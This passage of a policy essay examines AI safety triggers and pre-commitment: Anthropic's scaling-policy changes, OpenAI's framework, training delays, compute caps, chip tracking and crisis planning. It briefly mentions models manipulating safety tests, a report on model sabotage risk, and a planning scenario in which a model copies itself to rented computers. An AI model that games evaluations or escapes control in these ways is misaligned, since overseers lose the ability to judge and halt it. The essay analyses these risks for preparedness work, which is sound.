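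In principle, a framework like this settles which warnings to believe while the danger is still distant and nobody's product is at stake. But people can still doubt the danger when they set the threshold, when they judge whether a model has met it, and when they have to carry out the response. Suppose that detection stays at 80 per cent, that staff recognise a crossed threshold 60 per cent of the time, and that executives then honour the commitment 60 per cent of the time. The chance of protection is then about 29 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without pre-commitment and 80 per cent if every detection led to a response.

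Thresholds proved hard to set for distant dangers. Anthropic defined its second and third levels of protection in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, because it could not yet say what much stronger models would require. In May 2025, the month it first put the third level into force, it also amended a footnote so that that level's security rules no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and few companies could stop such people, but setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent late changes like this.

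OpenAI loosened its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version replaced a four-step scale of risk with two levels, "High" and "Critical", and stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promised to announce any such change publicly.

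Judging whether a model has met a threshold turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. In a February post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but that its tests could not show whether they had crossed it. In biology, for instance, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

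Anthropic handled that doubt well by applying the stricter protections anyway. A trigger that applies when a model might be dangerous requires less proof than one that applies only when the danger is certain, and the company found the protections manageable. But Anthropic also meant its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we aren't sure" was a weak argument for that.

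Anthropic's decision to drop its threshold for AI that does AI research raises more suspicion because of its timing. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case showing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept a much higher one. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not escape scrutiny altogether.

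By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set out two ways to meet the remaining threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Staff would have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra computing power and hiring, and know what the normal pace would have been. A doubling may be clear only after months, so this trigger could come late unless the company is willing to act on a forecast.

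It is hardest to act on a trigger when competitors carry on. For that reason, in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though Williams and Freund point out that the commitment had never been as firm as it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's admission that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold met, because doing so would be very expensive or even force a halt.

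According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, were critical at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow. Both reactions are consistent with what Anthropic did. It kept the protections it could maintain alone, but withdrew the promise that would have made it fall behind in the race, before it ever had to act on that promise.

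Laws could make companies honour their frameworks more reliably. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers still write their own frameworks, so the law does more to make them act on a trigger than to make them set one.

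### The delay of November 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work, though no published threshold required it. After the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause training, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", as Axios reported. By September, Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

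Anthropic's August risk report is an example of a warning with no response attached. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and saw signs that AI was speeding up research. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model, but it was not broadly slowing development.

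Anthropic's policy did not require the six-week delay to training that Dario Amodei announced in November. Since April, the policy had expressly left the company free to pause and no longer implied that it must. Belief in the danger therefore led to a costly action without a binding rule, which counts against the idea that only pre-commitment works. But Anthropic's leaders had believed in the danger for years, and a government run by sceptics would be a harder test.

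Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own capabilities research, and this rule is closer to a true trigger. The wait starts when training ends, which staff can observe, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Somebody must still decide which models count as advancing the frontier, and Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment, so the company could drop it.

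Forecasters expect the rule to do more than the longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue during it. A 14-day wait on every new model, if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over the research, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Presumably the small waits add up because each model helps to build the next.

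Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly weaker. Their estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model of how progress might accelerate, so it isn't independent support for Lifland's.

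Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the rule is absurdly weak. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the 50 to 85. The estimates give him some support, since on Gould and Bostock's figures even the 60-day wait would add about four months, whereas Amodei had spoken of an extra year or two.

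In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rules out a complete stop for now because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A stop, the strongest safeguard on offer, therefore still depends on what one company's leaders believe at the time.

### What triggers cost

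Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so an automatic response to them will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. That is tolerable if the response disrupts little and is easy to undo. A mistaken pause under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts wastes little time, but a rule that shut a data centre for six months would be abandoned after a few mistakes. A trigger tied to a rival's progress is also dangerous because a crash programme started on a false report may frighten the rival into starting its own.

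A fixed trigger can also become obsolete. One common proposal is to forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 every year. Suppose legislators set the limit at half of what a dangerous model needs today. Even at the slowest rate, a model with the same abilities would need only a third of today's amount a year later and would fit under the limit. Legislators could make the limit fall each year, but that would work only if they guessed the rate correctly.

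Rivals who know the threshold can work around it. Barnett describes developers spreading one training run over many small groups of chips, each within the rules, and governments stockpiling chips before an expected ban. Egypt exploited Israel's wait for certainty in much the same way in 1973. A rival might also deliberately set off a trigger, for example by faking a breakthrough so that the other side spends money or cuts corners on safety. Models may also become better able to detect and manipulate tests, according to Anthropic's policy.

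These problems underlie a disagreement over what a law should contain. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that officials should have this power, but expects their judgments to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so poor. His group sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. Such a cap would work much like a standing measure because it would apply all the time. It would require counting chips, which is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, but it would slow companies' research every day, even when there was no danger.

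### The case for collection

A pre-committed response depends on accurately measuring whether its trigger has been met. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that published thresholds differ substantially between AI developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Disagreement over where a threshold lies can also block action, as it has in climate negotiations.

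Most proposals for better measurement concern what happens inside the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) draws on a meeting of about 80 officials and experts that the policy research group held at the US Capitol in September 2025. Its options include signposts that describe abilities directly, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, because scores on academic tests are a poor measure of danger. The government would also test models itself and set up trusted channels for developers to report incidents. A central office, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, would put the evidence together.

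A signpost of this kind is half of a trigger; the other half is a response committed to in advance. Anthropic's experience suggests the signpost would be hard to interpret, but a government with its own testers would at least not have to rely on a company that loses money by declaring the threshold met. Outside evaluators have now begun working inside Anthropic, and Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

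Some triggers also depend on information about competitors. Anthropic has committed to following its stricter recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. It can't be confident without some means of checking, so better information about competitors would bring stronger protections into force. Better information would probably have the same effect on governments, because President Trump gave China as his reason for avoiding controls.

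Public documents show that Trump exaggerated when he said that China had virtually no controls on AI. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese rules that require providers of public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and 17 leading Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024. But Zhang and colleagues also say that existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, and that measures to prevent catastrophes remain underdeveloped. These documents would give an American official a better idea of what Chinese leaders fear, but no proof that China would slow down if the United States did.

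Collection matters most for a rival's secret work. A model that nobody knows about cannot set off a trigger, and the second version of the chain calculation probably describes this case better than the first. A government can often get evidence about domestic systems by requiring reports. The New York law that Zhang and colleagues describe gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's code of practice gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Such rules improve detection cheaply, but a foreign laboratory working in secret will not comply with them.

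### Planning by what a government could do

A government that can't say which AI danger is most likely can still ask what it could do about each one. Defence planners call this capability-based planning, where "capability" refers to the government's abilities, not an AI system's. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to AI because they think the usual method, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, fails when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a one in 100,000 chance a year. An influenza pandemic was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

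Planners using the method might imagine that an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. The researchers did this for four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that worried them, they looked for a scenario to fit each combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. American planners had shown the need for this, because 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

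The trial covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so the researchers treat the results as illustrations. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every strategy. If that held up in a larger study, officials could start work on them before agreeing on how likely the dangers were. The order was very different under one strategy, which counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright. Under that strategy, mobilising institutions helped in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing systems already in use helped in 32 per cent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could wreck the response.

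Planning of this sort mainly improves the last step, acting in time on a warning that leaders believe. In the first example, raising the chance of timely action from 50 to 100 per cent would double protection to 24 per cent, but leaders would still disbelieve seven warnings in ten.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more worried that governments will lose the ability to act. To halt dangerous AI, they would have to find and monitor AI chips, which he thinks is still practical because most of these chips are in relatively few large data centres. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. He therefore thinks creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Because people may not recognise the point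 of no return, he recommends tracking chips now, while it is fairly cheap.

That advice avoids a trigger, which makes sense if the signal might arrive too late to use. It only requires people to believe that a halt might be necessary. But chip tracking leaves the decision to halt for later, and a government that had kept the option might still refuse to use it.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), RAND researchers Matan Chorev and Joel Predd make a broader case for preparing for unwelcome events. They point out that American leaders could see the forces behind the attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take. They want officials to identify practical steps now, whether or not those officials expect AI to advance quickly.

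AI has more than one worst case, and the fear of China and the fear of losing control call for opposite responses. The most defensible measures are therefore those that help in both cases. Protecting model weights, for example, stops a rival from stealing an American lead and keeps a dangerous model out of other hands. In principle, this protection can also be in place before any warning arrives. But Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest standard of security, meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible and will probably require government help to reach.

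Resilience to AI accidents would also help in both cases. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that damaging incidents will become a normal part of using AI, and that countries that limit the damage may overtake those that adopt advanced AI first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains 10 a year from AI and loses 4 a year to accidents, while another starts a year later, gains 9 a year and loses 1. The first country is ahead for three years, the two are level after four, and the second leads from then on.

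This argument could appeal to leaders who don't believe in catastrophe, because it presents protection as a way of competing with China. Jackson applies it to futures between abundance and disaster, in which both countries survive long enough for the gains to accumulate. The argument would not hold if the first country used its early lead to disarm the second, or lost control of its systems in the first year.
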